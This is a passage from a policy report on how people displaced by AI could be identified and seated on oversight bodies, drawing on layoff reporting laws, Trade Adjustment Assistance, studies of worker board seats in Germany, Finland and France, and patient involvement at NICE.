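The most widely quoted figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs and counts the job cuts employers announce each month. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). They cited AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, or 28%, up from 1,265 in October, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). Over the first 11 months of 2026, employers cited AI for 142,393 of 692,510 cuts (about 21%), compared with 54,694 of 1,170,821 (about 5%) in the same months of 2025. Total cuts fell by 41% between the two periods.

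The monthly figure depends heavily on when a few large companies announce cuts, so its 16-fold rise from October to November probably doesn't mean that AI became 16 times as disruptive. Some of the announced cuts are years away. Procter & Gamble, which named AI among its reasons, plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so many of the people who will lose those jobs cannot yet know it. Human Resources Director cautions that Challenger counts the reasons employers give, not verified causes, and that some announced cuts never happen. Employers that hired too many people may attribute cuts to AI because that sounds better to investors than admitting a mistake, while others may avoid mentioning AI for fear of a public backlash.

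The count also covers only a small part of all job loss. US employers lay off or discharge roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of job turnover. Employers attributed an average of about 13,000 cuts a month to AI in 2026, less than 1% of that total. Small firms rarely announce layoffs, so their former employees hardly appear in Challenger's figures.

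Since March 2025, the notice that employers in New York State must file before a mass layoff has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed. An employer that ticks it must name the technology. More than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026, and none had cited AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). The companies included Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, all of which have discussed adopting AI, according to HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026). In December, Giella's *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026) reported that still no notice had cited AI.

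If AI had contributed to layoffs at one in fifty of those companies, and all of them had answered accurately, the chance that all 160 would leave the box blank would be about 4%. Either such layoffs are rare among New York's larger employers or some employers are not reporting them. National Law Review gives reasons why the form may miss some layoffs. The legislature never amended the underlying law, so employers may think the question is optional. They also have no definition of automation, and may not know whether to tick the box when AI was one of several causes.

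California has passed a more demanding law, SB 951, which takes effect in July 2027. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer's notice must give the number of jobs, the occupations, the tasks that the technology will take over and the type of AI system. The law covers workplaces that have had at least 75 people in the past year and layoffs of 50 or more within 30 days (GovBuddy, *SB 951*, 2026), so an employer that lays off 40 people every other month need not file anything. The employer is also the first to judge whether AI was a substantial cause.

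A federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would go further by requiring companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that were "substantially due" to AI. The Department of Labor would publish the results every quarter. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the bill in autumn 2025, and three members of the House introduced a version in June 2026, but Congress has not passed it. The Conference Board's *Congress Considers Legislation on AI Labor Impact and Data Collection* describes a rival bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, under which employers would volunteer information about how they use AI without attributing particular job losses to it. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the rival bill.

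Voluntary reporting would probably miss the firms with the most to hide. Mandatory reporting would still not establish what caused a job loss. In its *Policy Backgrounder*, the Conference Board expects that even with better data it will be hard to tell whether AI was the main cause, a contributing factor or merely part of a broader reorganisation. All of these schemes also count jobs without naming the people who lost them, so someone would still have to identify those people.

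### People never hired

Someone who is laid off knows that she had a job. But when a law firm stops recruiting junior staff, nobody can tell which of the hundreds of graduates who might have applied would have got the ten places it used to fill.

Californian legislators tried to deal with this in SB 951, which defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as the permanent end of hiring or contracting for an occupation or position, caused at least partly by the employer's use of AI or other automation. The definition applies even if people already in the occupation keep their jobs. Because it includes contracting, it could also cover an agency that stops commissioning freelance translators. Earlier versions of the bill, described in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have made employers notify the state of such a cessation or pay up to $500 a day. Legislators removed that duty before passing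 the bill. The final law calls only for a report on AI and hiring by January 2028, which may recommend a public notice requirement.

New York may get figures on displacement sooner. Its legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would require listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report each year how AI has affected their workforce. They would have to report people displaced, hours cut and positions they chose not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul has until the end of 2026 to decide whether to sign it, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. One critic of self-reporting, quoted by National Law Review, would rather get data on AI use from AI labs. Such data might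 show which tasks people have handed to AI, but not who used to do them.

To be considered for a seat on an oversight body, people who were never hired will have to identify themselves. A graduate could show that she trained for an occupation, applied for many jobs in it and found that vacancies had collapsed after firms adopted AI. This evidence is more about her occupation than about her, but it is probably the best she can offer.

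### Trade Adjustment Assistance

The United States has previously certified workers as having lost their jobs because of one economic force, foreign trade. Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962, offered these workers income support and retraining. Under the strict original test, a tariff concession had to be the major cause of a rise in imports, and the imports had to be the major cause of the job losses. The government approved no workers' petition until 1969.

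The Trade Act of 1974 relaxed the test. Imports now had to have "contributed importantly" to the job losses, so they had to be an important cause but not necessarily the biggest one. A group of three workers, a union, an employer or a state official could file a petition. Labor Department investigators then checked whether a significant number of people at the firm had lost their jobs or were about to, whether its sales or output had fallen, and whether competing imports had contributed. They could demand the firm's records and ask its customers whether they had switched to foreign suppliers. Congress later added workers whose employers had moved production abroad.

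Approval covered a group of workers, so an individual only had to show that she had lost her job in the approved part of the firm during the approved period, not that imports had caused her own job loss. The Department certified millions of workers this way. For most of the programme's history, however, it covered only firms that made goods, a limit that would exclude most of the office workers AI is likely to displace.

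Economists disagree about how much the programme helped. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet's evaluation for the Department of Labor (2012) found that participants earned less over four years than similar people claiming ordinary unemployment benefit. Benjamin Hyman reached a more favourable result in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), using data on about 300,000 workers. Some investigators approved more petitions than others, and cases were assigned to them nearly at random, so Hyman could compare similar workers with and without approval. Those with approval earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, although the annual gain had disappeared by the end.

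Hyman's method is as relevant here as his result. It worked only because investigators applying the same legal test to similar cases reached different conclusions, so whether a worker was officially counted as having lost her job to trade depended partly on which investigator handled her case.

The Department's authority to certify new groups lapsed on 1 July 2022, and Congress does not appear to have restored it. Workers with earlier certificates could continue to claim. A similar programme for AI would start with less evidence, because customs officials record imports but no official records a firm's use of a language model. Disclosure rules could help. The Economic Policy Institute's *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI* proposes that employers tell workers about the monitoring and automated decision systems they use. If the rule also covered systems that take over tasks,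 a group of former employees could file a petition without an admission from their employer.

### How errors add up

Even a fairly accurate test would certify many of the wrong people if AI caused only a small share of layoffs. Suppose officials examine 100,000 laid-off workers with a test that correctly certifies 80% of those displaced by AI and wrongly certifies 10% of everyone else.

| | AI displaced 2% | AI displaced 10% |
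|---|---|---|
| People displaced by AI | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly certified | 1,600 | 8,000 |
| Wrongly certified | 9,800 | 9,000 |
| Total certified | 11,400 | 17,000 |
| Share of certified people whom AI displaced | 14% | 47% |

With a true share of 2%, about six in seven of the people with certificates lost their jobs for some other reason. The test is equally accurate in both columns, but the results differ because the group who lost their jobs for other reasons is so large that even 10% of it is many people.

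Nobody knows what share of layoffs AI causes. If it matched the 21% of announced cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2026, 68% of the certificates would be correct. Among all layoffs, including the many at small firms, the share could easily be closer to 2%. Officials could make the register more accurate by considering only large announced layoffs, but this would leave out freelancers and people from small firms. They could also make the test stricter. If it wrongly certified only 1% of people laid off for other reasons and still caught 80% of those displaced by AI, 62% of the certificates would be correct even with a true share of 2%. In practice, a stricter test would probably miss more displaced people, as the trade programme did in its first seven years.

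These errors would be expensive in a benefits programme, where every certificate costs money. But only one person fills a seat, so officials could spend a week checking a single candidate's history, interviewing former colleagues and asking the employer for documents, which they could never do for 100,000 people. The errors matter much more if everyone on the register gets a vote, since most voters might then have no connection to AI. Even that may do limited harm, because someone who lost a job to a factory closure also knows what it is like to retrain at 50, though not how a firm introduces an AI system or what it tells staff beforehand.

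### When shared experience helps

The effort to find displaced people is worthwhile only if they would represent one another better than a capable outsider would. Political theorists call it descriptive representation when representatives share important characteristics or experiences with the people they speak for. One of these theorists, Jane Mansbridge, defends it under certain conditions in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* (1999). She accepts that choosing people for what they have in common with a group may mean passing over more skilled advocates, and that it can encourage the false belief that all members of the group think alike.

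Mansbridge argues that the benefits are most likely to exceed these costs in four situations. The first is when members of the group distrust outsiders too much to speak openly to them. The second is when the group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that the issue is too new for parties and organisations to have worked out positions on it. The third is when society has treated the group as unfit to govern. The fourth is when past discrimination has made the group doubt that the system is legitimate, so that seeing its own members in office makes decisions easier to accept.

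Her example of uncrystallised interests is from 1993, when Carol Moseley Braun was the only Black member of the US Senate. The Senate was about to renew a design patent for an emblem that included the Confederate flag. Few other senators had thought about it, and it had not come up in any election campaign. Moseley Braun saw at once what the emblem meant and argued against the renewal. She had only one vote in a hundred, but she persuaded the Senate to reverse an earlier vote by telling colleagues something they had not noticed.

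People displaced by AI fit this condition well. No party has a settled position on whether a firm should pay the staff whose recorded calls trained their replacement, or on what it owes freelancers when commissions stop. An outsider can look up the unemployment figures but may not think to ask about the calls. Displaced people may also distrust the body's other members, particularly if they see those members as the ones who took their jobs. The historical conditions fit less well, because most displaced people belonged to the ordinary workforce until recently. The case for descriptive representation is therefore strongest while the issues are new, and could weaken once unions, parties and campaigners take them up.

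Representatives need more than shared experience. Suzanne Dovi argues in *Preferable Descriptive Representatives* (2002) that a good representative also keeps close relationships with the group's worse-off members. On that view, a software engineer who lost their job to AI but lives on savings and knows no other displaced people would be a poor choice.

### Four ways to fill the seat

A body could ask unions to nominate someone, let people on a register elect a member, pick someone from the register at random, or leave the choice to a minister. Each method handles some likely difficulties better than others.

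| Method | Low union coverage | Gap between people in and out of work | Disagreement among displaced people | Seat-holder finds a new job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union nomination | Leaves out most workers | Wide, since most members have jobs | The union decides on one position | Little changes, because the union holds the seat |
| Election from a register | No obstacle | Narrow if the register is accurate | Large occupations outvote small ones | Electors can judge at the next vote |
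| Lottery from a register | No obstacle | Narrow if the register is accurate | Different views get a turn over the years | The body can let her finish a short term |
| Ministerial appointment | No obstacle | Depends on the minister | The minister picks which view to hear | The minister can keep or replace her |

Nomination by unions is the easiest method to start with, because unions have staff, lawyers and people to report back to. But they represent few American workers, and a member who loses her job usually stops paying dues and voting in union elections. Members who still have jobs may want an employer to share the gains from AI through higher pay, while she would prefer it to spend the money on rehiring. The gap between unions and unemployed workers is smaller in countries such as Denmark, Sweden and Belgium, where unions help to run unemployment insurance and people have a reason to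 stay members when they are out of work. Some unions also have financial ties to AI companies, which raises a worry about capture.

In France, unions and employers' organisations run Unédic, which manages unemployment insurance, and groups of unemployed people have no seats on its board. This led to a dispute in the winter of 1997–98, when unemployed protesters occupied benefit offices and demanded, among other things, their own representation. A 1998 law created liaison committees for jobseekers at the public employment service. These committees are closer to a separate council than to a seat on a board, and the unions kept their places at Unédic.

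An election would give the seat-holder the clearest mandate if people voted. But few poor residents voted when local agencies in the American anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s let them elect board members. Daniel Patrick Moynihan's history *Maximum Feasible Misunderstanding* (1969) records turnouts below 1% in Los Angeles and below 5% in Boston, Philadelphia and Cleveland. Displaced people would be more scattered than the residents of one poor neighbourhood, and many would never have heard of the body. A candidate from a large, well-connected occupation such as programming could win with a few hundred votes.

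The anti-poverty boards have a sensible way to handle members whose circumstances change. Federal law reserves at least a third of their seats for representatives whom low-income residents choose through a democratic procedure, but the representatives need not be poor themselves. A member who gets a better job can therefore stay for as long as the residents want her. An AI body could likewise require that a candidate had been displaced within, say, the past three years, and then let her serve a full term whatever happened next. Removing her for finding work would be perverse, since it would make her choose between the seat and a new job.

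Some evidence suggests that experience continues to matter after circumstances improve. In *White-Collar Government* (2013), Nicholas Carnes found that members of Congress who had spent more of their earlier careers in working-class jobs voted further to the left on economic issues than other members, even within the same party, although all of them were by then earning a congressional salary. But people who move from manual work into Congress are unusual, and having had a working-class job is different from having lost one.

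A lottery avoids campaigning and gives people from small occupations the same chance as everyone else. But any mistakes in the register carry over into the draw. In the example with a true share of 2%, only 14% of names drawn from the certified group would belong to people displaced by AI. Officials would need to check each name and draw again, perhaps six or seven times on average. A randomly chosen person may also not want to spend evenings reading technical papers, and may have no organisation to help her.

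Ministers can appoint someone quickly and without a register. They can look for a person with a well-documented case who knows others in the same position and wants the work. Governments already fill most AI councils this way, so it would need little new law. But a minister who is promoting the adoption of AI has an incentive to choose a displaced person with a positive story about retraining. An open call for applications, with a panel that includes unemployed people's organisations to draw up the shortlist, would reduce that risk.

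No method lets one person express all the disagreements among people displaced by AI. An illustrator may want strict limits on training AI with artists' work, a call-centre worker may care only about benefits, and a programmer who now runs a small business using AI may want fewer rules. A separate council of displaced people could debate these differences and send one of its members to the main body, with instructions to report minority views as well. The main body's rules would have to allow this, and the rules of Canada's 2019 advisory council do not.

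Ireland had a similar arrangement for unemployed people in general. The Irish National Organisation of the Unemployed, a federation founded in 1987, gained a place on the National Economic and Social Forum when the government set it up in 1993, with unemployment around 15%. The organisation sat with politicians, unions, employers and other community groups, and in 1996 it joined the talks on a national agreement covering pay and social policy. The forum's 1994 report on long-term unemployment recommended a local employment service, which the government began to create the following year. Many other forum members also wanted this service, so it is hard to say how much the organisation's seat contributed. The organisation already had local centres and several years of campaigning experience when it got the seat, and people displaced by AI do not yet have anything comparable.

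## Worker seats on company boards

Company boards provide the best measurements of what happens when a group with no formal say gains a minority of the votes. There are thousands of boards, so they are easier to study than a single seat on an Irish forum, whose contribution is hard to judge.

### How German boards work

A German stock corporation has an executive board that runs the business and a supervisory board that appoints the executives, sets their pay and can dismiss them. The supervisory board usually also has to approve the largest investments. In firms with 500 to 2,000 employees, workers elect one third of the supervisory board. In larger firms they elect half, but shareholders have the casting vote. Coal, iron and steel firms with more than 1,000 employees have full parity, so shareholders have no casting vote.

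Worker representatives have the same rights as other board members. All or most must be employees of the firm, depending on its size, although unions can nominate outsiders for some seats on the largest boards. The representatives owe their legal duty to the company rather than to the people who elected them. Votes are often unanimous, which suggests that the two sides settle most disagreements before voting.

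Other European countries have milder versions. Worker-participation.eu's *Board level employee representation* finds that workers get anywhere from one seat to half the board, and that the minimum company size for these rules ranges from 25 to 1,000 employees.

### The prediction that workers would consume the firm

In 1979 the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling predicted that under codetermination, workers would turn the firm's assets into pay and other benefits for themselves, and investors would then stop supplying capital. They forecast "a significant reduction in the country's capital stock", higher unemployment and lower incomes for workers (quoted in Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, *What Does Codetermination Do?*, 2021).

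Economists call the mechanism hold-up. Suppose a machine costs 100, will produce output worth 125, and could be resold for only 40 once installed. After installation, the firm and its workers bargain over the difference of 85 between the machine's output and its resale value. If workers can claim 20% of that, they get 17 and the owner keeps 108, a profit of 8. If board seats raise the workers' share to 40%, they get 34 and the owner keeps 91, a loss of 9. An owner who foresees this loss does not buy the machine, although it would produce more than it costs. In general, if *c* is the cost, *r* the resale value and *s* the workers' share, the owner will invest only if the output is worth at least *c* + *s*(*c* − *r*)/(1 − *s*). For the machine in the example, that minimum is 115 when the workers' share is 20% and 140 when it is 40%.

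Jensen and Meckling also pointed out that firms rarely adopt codetermination voluntarily, which they would do if it made everyone better off. Defenders reply that an employer may turn down a larger total if its own share would shrink. They also expect seats to encourage workers to invest in skills that are useful to only one employer. Workers often hesitate to learn such skills because the employer may later break its promises of promotion or job security, and representatives on the board make those promises easier to believe.

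### Germany's 1994 reform

Simple comparisons of firms with and without worker directors can be misleading. Norwegian firms with worker directors pay more than other firms, but they also tend to be larger and more unionised, which accounts for most of the gap.

A political compromise in Germany made a fairer comparison possible. From 1952, nearly all stock corporations, however small, had to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board. In 1994 the government wanted to abolish this rule for firms with up to 500 employees, and the opposition wanted to keep it. They agreed that existing corporations would keep their worker seats permanently, while small corporations registered on or after 10 August 1994 would have none.

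In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2020) compared stock corporations founded in the two years before the cutoff with those founded in the two years after. A firm registered in June 1994 and one registered in October faced much the same economy, but only the first had worker directors. The rule changed who sat on boards. Among small listed corporations, workers held 29.9% of seats in those founded before 1994 and 3.0% in those founded later.

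Older firms might still have paid more because they were older. To allow for this, the economists made the same comparison among limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect, and subtracted any difference they found there. A rush of registrations just after the cutoff would have suggested that owners were waiting to avoid worker directors, but the economists found none. Owners had little time to plan, since the compromise became law within weeks.

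Worker directors had almost no effect on wages. After adjusting for differences between the firms' employees, Jäger and colleagues estimated that firms with worker directors paid 0.4% to 2.3% more, but they could not distinguish these figures from zero. Their more precise comparisons rule out an effect above about 4% with this adjustment, or about 8% without it. By comparison, unionised American workers typically earn 10% to 20% more than others. The seats also did not narrow pay gaps within firms or raise the share of income going to labour. Firms that produced more per worker paid slightly higher wages, but this link was about equally weak with and without worker directors.

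The evidence goes against Jensen and Meckling's prediction about investment. Firms with worker directors had an estimated 56% to 80% more buildings, equipment, patents and other fixed assets per worker. These estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could be close to zero, but they make a large decrease unlikely.

Several studies reviewed by Jäger, Noy and Schoefer find no cluster of firms just below the size at which the rules on worker directors begin to apply. If worker directors were very costly, owners would presumably keep some companies small to avoid them. However, a study by Sebastian Sick, covered in mind.eu.com's *Germany: decline of codetermination continues*, describes various other ways German companies can get around the law. The two findings are compatible, because a company that can legally avoid the rules has no need to stay small.

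Most of the firms in the 1994 reform had fewer than 500 employees, and shareholders kept two thirds of the seats. The results therefore provide little evidence about boards on which workers have half the votes.

### Finland: a voice without much power

Finland's 1991 law gave workers even less formal power. Employees of firms with at least 150 staff gained a right to representation, but each firm could negotiate its form with them. If they failed to agree, workers could fill 20% of the places on either a board or the management group, whichever the firm chose. These representatives had no say in hiring or paying managers, setting wages or dealing with strikes.

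*Voice at Work* (Harju, Jäger and Schoefer, 2024) cites a 1992 survey showing that the law quickly had an effect. About 81% of firms with 150 to 199 employees had arranged worker representation or were planning to. Most firms with representation put workers on the management team, where almost none of them could vote.

Harju and colleagues compared firms that had at least 150 employees in 1988 with somewhat smaller firms, before and after the law. Using 1988 headcounts kept firms from leaving the group by shrinking later. Output per worker rose by about 7% relative to the smaller firms, although the data are compatible with anything from roughly 1% to 13%. The rate at which employees left and became unemployed or otherwise stopped working fell by about two percentage points, or 14%, while the rate at which they moved to other jobs hardly changed. Pay rose by perhaps 2%, a result on the edge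 of statistical significance.

The fall in job losses came during a severe recession, when Finnish unemployment rose from 3.5% to about 16.5%. One explanation is that representatives helped workers believe bad news. Managers who want concessions have a reason to exaggerate a firm's troubles, so workers may reject a cut in hours even when the alternative is redundancies. A representative who has seen the accounts can tell colleagues whether the threat is real. Workers probably did not accept lower pay to keep their jobs, since wages did not fall relative to those in smaller firms.

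In a 2020 survey of 111 of these representatives, fewer than 5% thought they could influence strategic decisions, and fewer than 20% thought they could influence wages. One told Harju and colleagues that "we can't make any decisions, everything comes already decided". Others described passing ideas from staff to managers and bringing managers' explanations back to staff.

*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026), a later overview, concludes that arrangements close to "pure voice" appear to raise productivity and make jobs more stable without shifting formal power. This is the most encouraging result for anyone proposing a non-voting seat, but it comes from one country in an unusual decade. A weaker Finnish reform in 2008, which extended workplace representation to firms with 20 to 30 employees, had little effect.

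Representatives also need to know something that the board does not. In a theoretical model by Clément Lyon-Caen of Université Toulouse 1 Capitole, employee directors make a firm more valuable only if the information they bring exceeds a threshold, which is higher when the outside directors are better. A displaced person would likewise add less to a body that already had good evidence on job losses than to one made up of engineers and investors.

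### France: one or two seats in a hostile setting

Germany and Finland have fairly cooperative labour relations, so worker directors might do worse where unions and employers distrust each other. France provides a test. In 2015 it extended its requirement for worker directors from companies with at least 5,000 employees in the country to those with at least 1,000. Each company had to give one worker a board seat with full voting rights, or two workers if the board had twelve or more directors. Both unions and employers had typically opposed extending such seats to private companies.

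Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke (2025), in *A Seat at the Table*, compared firms just above 1,000 employees with firms just below. Since 2002, firms with at least 1,000 employees had also had to offer retraining leave to workers they dismissed in large groups, so the economists looked at how the difference between larger and smaller firms changed after 2015. They measured this change both for the average firm in each group and for the jump in outcomes at the threshold.

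The table gives their estimates for two measures of job security, in percentage points. An asterisk marks a result statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Firms compared | Fixed-term share, group averages | Fixed-term share, jump at 1,000 | Separation rate, group averages | Separation rate, jump at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 250 employees of the threshold | −0.4 | −1.1* | −0.2 | −1.4 |
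| Within about 160 to 180 | −1.0* | −1.6* | 0.0 | −2.4 |
| Within about 110 to 120 | −1.1* | −2.2* | −0.6 | −3.6* |

Fixed-term contracts made up only about 5% of jobs in these firms, so a fall of one or two percentage points is substantial. Mina and colleagues conclude that separations fell too, but the evidence for that is much weaker, since only one of the six estimates is significant and the group averages barely moved. The fall appears in manufacturing and other production firms but not in services, which do much of the work exposed to AI.

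Most of the wage estimates were close to zero, and the firms' performance did not suffer. The samples may have been too small to detect some effects. Firms also had until 2017 to appoint their worker directors, and the data stop in 2019, so slower effects would not show up.

### Effects on whole countries

All of these studies compare one group of firms with another. If codetermination improved pay everywhere, perhaps because other firms had to compete for staff, these comparisons would not show it. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer looked for wider effects by studying ten reforms between 1960 and 2019 in a sample of 14 European countries. Six concerned company boards and four concerned workplace representation. For each reform, they combined other countries into a weighted average that had resembled the reforming country beforehand, then followed both for ten years.

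They found no significant change in the growth of wages, productivity or GDP per head, in labour's share of income, in investment, or in the share of income going to the bottom 90%. They also found no clear evidence of fewer strikes. But they studied only ten reforms, and governments often passed these in a crisis together with other laws. Many of the reforms also wrote existing practice into law. The results are evidence against a large economic effect in either direction, but the analysis could easily have missed a modest one.

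### Studies that find larger effects

Larger effects mostly appear where workers have more power, but the studies that find them are generally less reliable. Kim, Maug and Schneider (2016), in *Labor Representation in Governance as an Insurance Mechanism*, studied how German firms fared when their industries went through bad periods. In firms whose workers held half the board seats, skilled employees were protected against layoffs but earned 3.3% less, which the economists interpret as the price of insurance. Shareholders were no better or worse off. Udoieva-Wagner and Rapp (2025), in *Board-Level Employee Representation and Risk Sharing Between Shareholders and Employees*, use the 1976 law that introduced near-parity as a natural experiment and also interpret its effects as risk sharing.

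The protection did not extend to unskilled manual workers. Kim and colleagues note that these workers lack real representation on the boards. If workers in the same firm can be left out, people who no longer work there have even less reason to expect worker directors to protect them.

Kim and colleagues rely on the 2,000-employee rule, so they compare boards where workers hold half the seats with boards where they hold a third. The 1994 study compares a third with none, using firms' founding dates, which are less likely than size to reflect other differences between firms. It mostly covers smaller firms and does not focus on downturns. Both studies could be right if worker directors do little in normal times but protect some jobs in a downturn when they have half the seats. The Finnish recession result fits that pattern, although the Finnish representatives had far less formal power.

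Jan Svejnar's 1981 study of full parity in German coal, iron and steel found that it raised wages by 6%. He compared average wages in those industries with wages elsewhere before and after the 1951 law, so other changes in those industries at the time could have affected the result. There is also some evidence of a cost to shareholders, as Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid found in 2004 that companies where workers held half the board seats had lower stock market valuations than those where workers held a third. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer point out that if the loss were large, more firms should have stayed just below 2,000 employees to avoid having to give workers half the seats.

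The closest evidence on automation comes from works councils rather than boards. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) combines German employment records with data on which plants adopted industrial robots between 2015 and 2018. After a plant adopted robots, its existing workers were less likely to lose their jobs if it had a works council. In a shorter article on the same research, Findeisen and colleagues add that this protection was greatest where firms could easily replace their workers. Councils also prevented wage losses among the workers most exposed to automation, and plants with councils trained staff more and became more productive.

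Besides their near-veto over monitoring technology, works councils have a say over dismissals, which board members lack. Employees also decide whether to elect a council, so plants with one may differ in other ways, such as having better managers or more determined workers. The results therefore don't show that a board seat would protect people from automation. They do suggest that representatives can influence how a firm introduces a machine without stopping it. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2020) found in *Robots and Worker Voice* that, among more than 20,000 European workplaces, those with employee representation were more likely to use robots. This is only a correlation, but one would expect the opposite if representatives usually blocked new technology.

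### Why the usual effects are small

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer suggest that worker directors change little because they have little authority, because European workers already have an informal say, or because unions and labour laws already serve much of the same purpose.

The evidence best supports the point about authority. Shareholders can outvote worker directors almost everywhere. Swedish managing directors describe worker directors as completely inactive in discussions of strategy, although nearly all say that workplace union representatives have a large influence over working conditions. The more powerful arrangements in Germany seem to have larger effects, but the Economic Policy Institute's *Codetermination and power in the workplace* notes that the most credible evidence is about arrangements that hardly restrict employers, and that good evidence on stronger ones is scarce. Lack of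 authority cannot explain why productivity rose in Finland, where representatives had little. It explains the lack of wage gains better than it explains the benefits of sharing information.

Informal influence may explain part of the pattern, since a formal seat adds less when managers already consult staff. In a 2013 European survey, just under half of managers in firms without worker representatives said that employees had been directly involved in the firm's most important recent decision. In firms with representatives, 60% of managers said the representatives had been involved. Managers may overstate how much they consult staff, however, and the explanation fits some countries badly. When Harju and colleagues ranked countries by how much say workers reported having over their own work in 2015, Finland came first and Germany was near the bottom. If informal influence left formal representation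 with nothing to add, the Finnish reform should have done less than the German one. France also had similar results to Germany despite its hostile labour relations.

The overlap explanation has the weakest support. If collective agreements already set wages, worker directors should make more difference in industries where such agreements cover fewer workers. Jäger and colleagues checked this in Germany and found effects on pay close to zero in those industries too. In an earlier version of the review, Jäger, Noy and Schoefer call this explanation the most speculative of the three. The estimated pay effects in Germany were somewhat larger in industries with more works councils, which weakly suggests the reverse of overlap. Worker directors may be more effective when they have the support of an organisation, which a displaced person sitting alone on a public body would lack.

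### What applies to AI oversight

The finding that worker directors do not drive away investment is less reassuring about seats for people displaced by AI. A current employee usually wants the firm to invest because her job depends on its survival. Jäger and colleagues quote Berthold Huber, a worker representative at Siemens, who described the aim as "the long-term safeguarding of the company through investments and innovations". A translator whose agency replaced her with software has no such reason to want the agency or the software's developer to prosper. She might reasonably support a heavy levy on AI companies that their own staff would oppose.

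That does not necessarily make her a danger to investment. Hold-up requires the power to take a share of the returns, which a member of an advisory council does not have. A regulator that could impose levies would have that power, and no study of company boards shows how displaced people with seats on it would vote.

Worker seats on the boards of AI developers would not represent people who lose their jobs to AI at other companies. Under German-style rules, a developer's own employees would elect the representatives, so an accountant who lost her job at one of the developer's customers would have no vote. The employees might raise useful concerns about safety or working conditions, but their pay depends on selling systems that may replace people elsewhere.

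Seats for existing workers can also disadvantage people trying to get hired. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer cite evidence from Finland and Germany that workplace representation leads firms to hire fewer people, although other research finds faster employment growth. The robot study followed only people who already had jobs when the robots arrived, so it does not show what happened to those the plants would otherwise have hired. A union representative on an AI body could win strong protection against redundancy and leave graduates facing a longer hiring freeze. This is a good reason to treat a labour seat and a seat for displaced people as separate.

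The benefit of sharing information is more likely to apply to seats for displaced people, but only in part. Worker representatives on company boards see the workplace every day, learn about the firm's plans, and can explain those plans to colleagues. A displaced person can describe how an employer introduced an AI system, what it told staff, and which tasks the software did badly. But that knowledge goes out of date, and she has no workplace to report back to. A separate council or an organisation of displaced people could supply newer cases and pass news from the oversight body back to displaced people.

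Worker representatives in several countries also complain that managers consult them about strategy only after making up their minds. Members of an AI body could face the same problem if officials showed them finished proposals. A non-voting member who reads an early draft of a rule on redundancy notice could point out a gap while it is still easy to fix. Members of Australia's forum may be able to see their government's review at a similarly early stage.

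## Patient seats on bodies that appraise medicines

Patients who appear before a medicines committee resemble people displaced by AI more closely than worker directors do, but the evidence on patients' influence is weaker. Economists were able to compare wages and investment in firms with and without worker directors, whereas most researchers studying patients' influence have asked committee members whether they found the patients' contributions useful.

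### One appraisal from start to finish

When a NICE committee recommends a treatment, the National Health Service (NHS) in England normally has to start funding it within three months. The committees therefore have more power than the AI councils in Canada and Australia. NICE's manual for these appraisals (2022, last updated in March 2026) gives patients several chances to be heard, but among patients and the public, only the committee's lay members take part in the decision.

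Suppose a company has a new drug for ulcerative colitis, a chronic bowel disease. NICE first sets the scope, which covers who might take the drug, which existing treatments to compare it with, and which outcomes to count. Patient organisations can comment on the draft. If nobody points out then that patients care about keeping a job, the committee may have no data on it later.

The company then submits its trial results and an economic model, and an independent academic group checks them. Patient organisations send written accounts of life with the disease and nominate patient experts. NICE usually selects no more than two, looking for one person with direct experience of the condition and, if possible, the drug, and another from a patient, carer or professional organisation. Under NICE's *Non-staff reimbursement policy* (2025), patient experts can receive £75 for a meeting of up to four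 hours and £150 for a longer one.

Two or three committee members prepare the topic and present it to their colleagues. One of them, the lay lead, concentrates on the evidence from patients and carers.

Patient experts comment on the evidence and answer questions in the first part of the committee meeting, which the public can watch. When NICE appraised vedolizumab, a drug for ulcerative colitis, two patient experts described how the disease stopped people working, studying and finding a partner. They also explained why patients wanted to put off surgery, which is irreversible and may affect fertility. In *Expertise, experience, and excellence*, Norburn and Thomas (2021), who both work for NICE, credit this testimony with leading the committee to conclude that avoiding surgery was important to patients.

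Patient experts, who know the disease, have no vote at NICE and have to leave before the committee makes its decision in private. Every committee also has at least two lay members, who stay and have the same votes as the doctors and economists. Lay members take a general view across many topics and need not have had the disease, and may never have met anyone with it before the meeting.

If the committee's draft advice is to reject or restrict the drug, NICE normally allows 28 days for comments. The committee then meets again, and the chair may invite a patient expert back. Patient organisations that took part can also appeal against the final recommendation. In simpler appraisals, such as those that only compare a drug's costs with those of a similar treatment, NICE does not routinely invite patient experts.

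Patient groups have wanted more than this. BioCentury's *Accounting for input* (2016) reports that they could not tell whether their input affected decisions, and that NICE was unwilling to let patients take part in making them. NICE made an exception for diagnostic tests. Norburn and Thomas report that a patient or carer who knew the condition or the test joined the committee for that topic only, with a full vote, alongside the two regular lay members.

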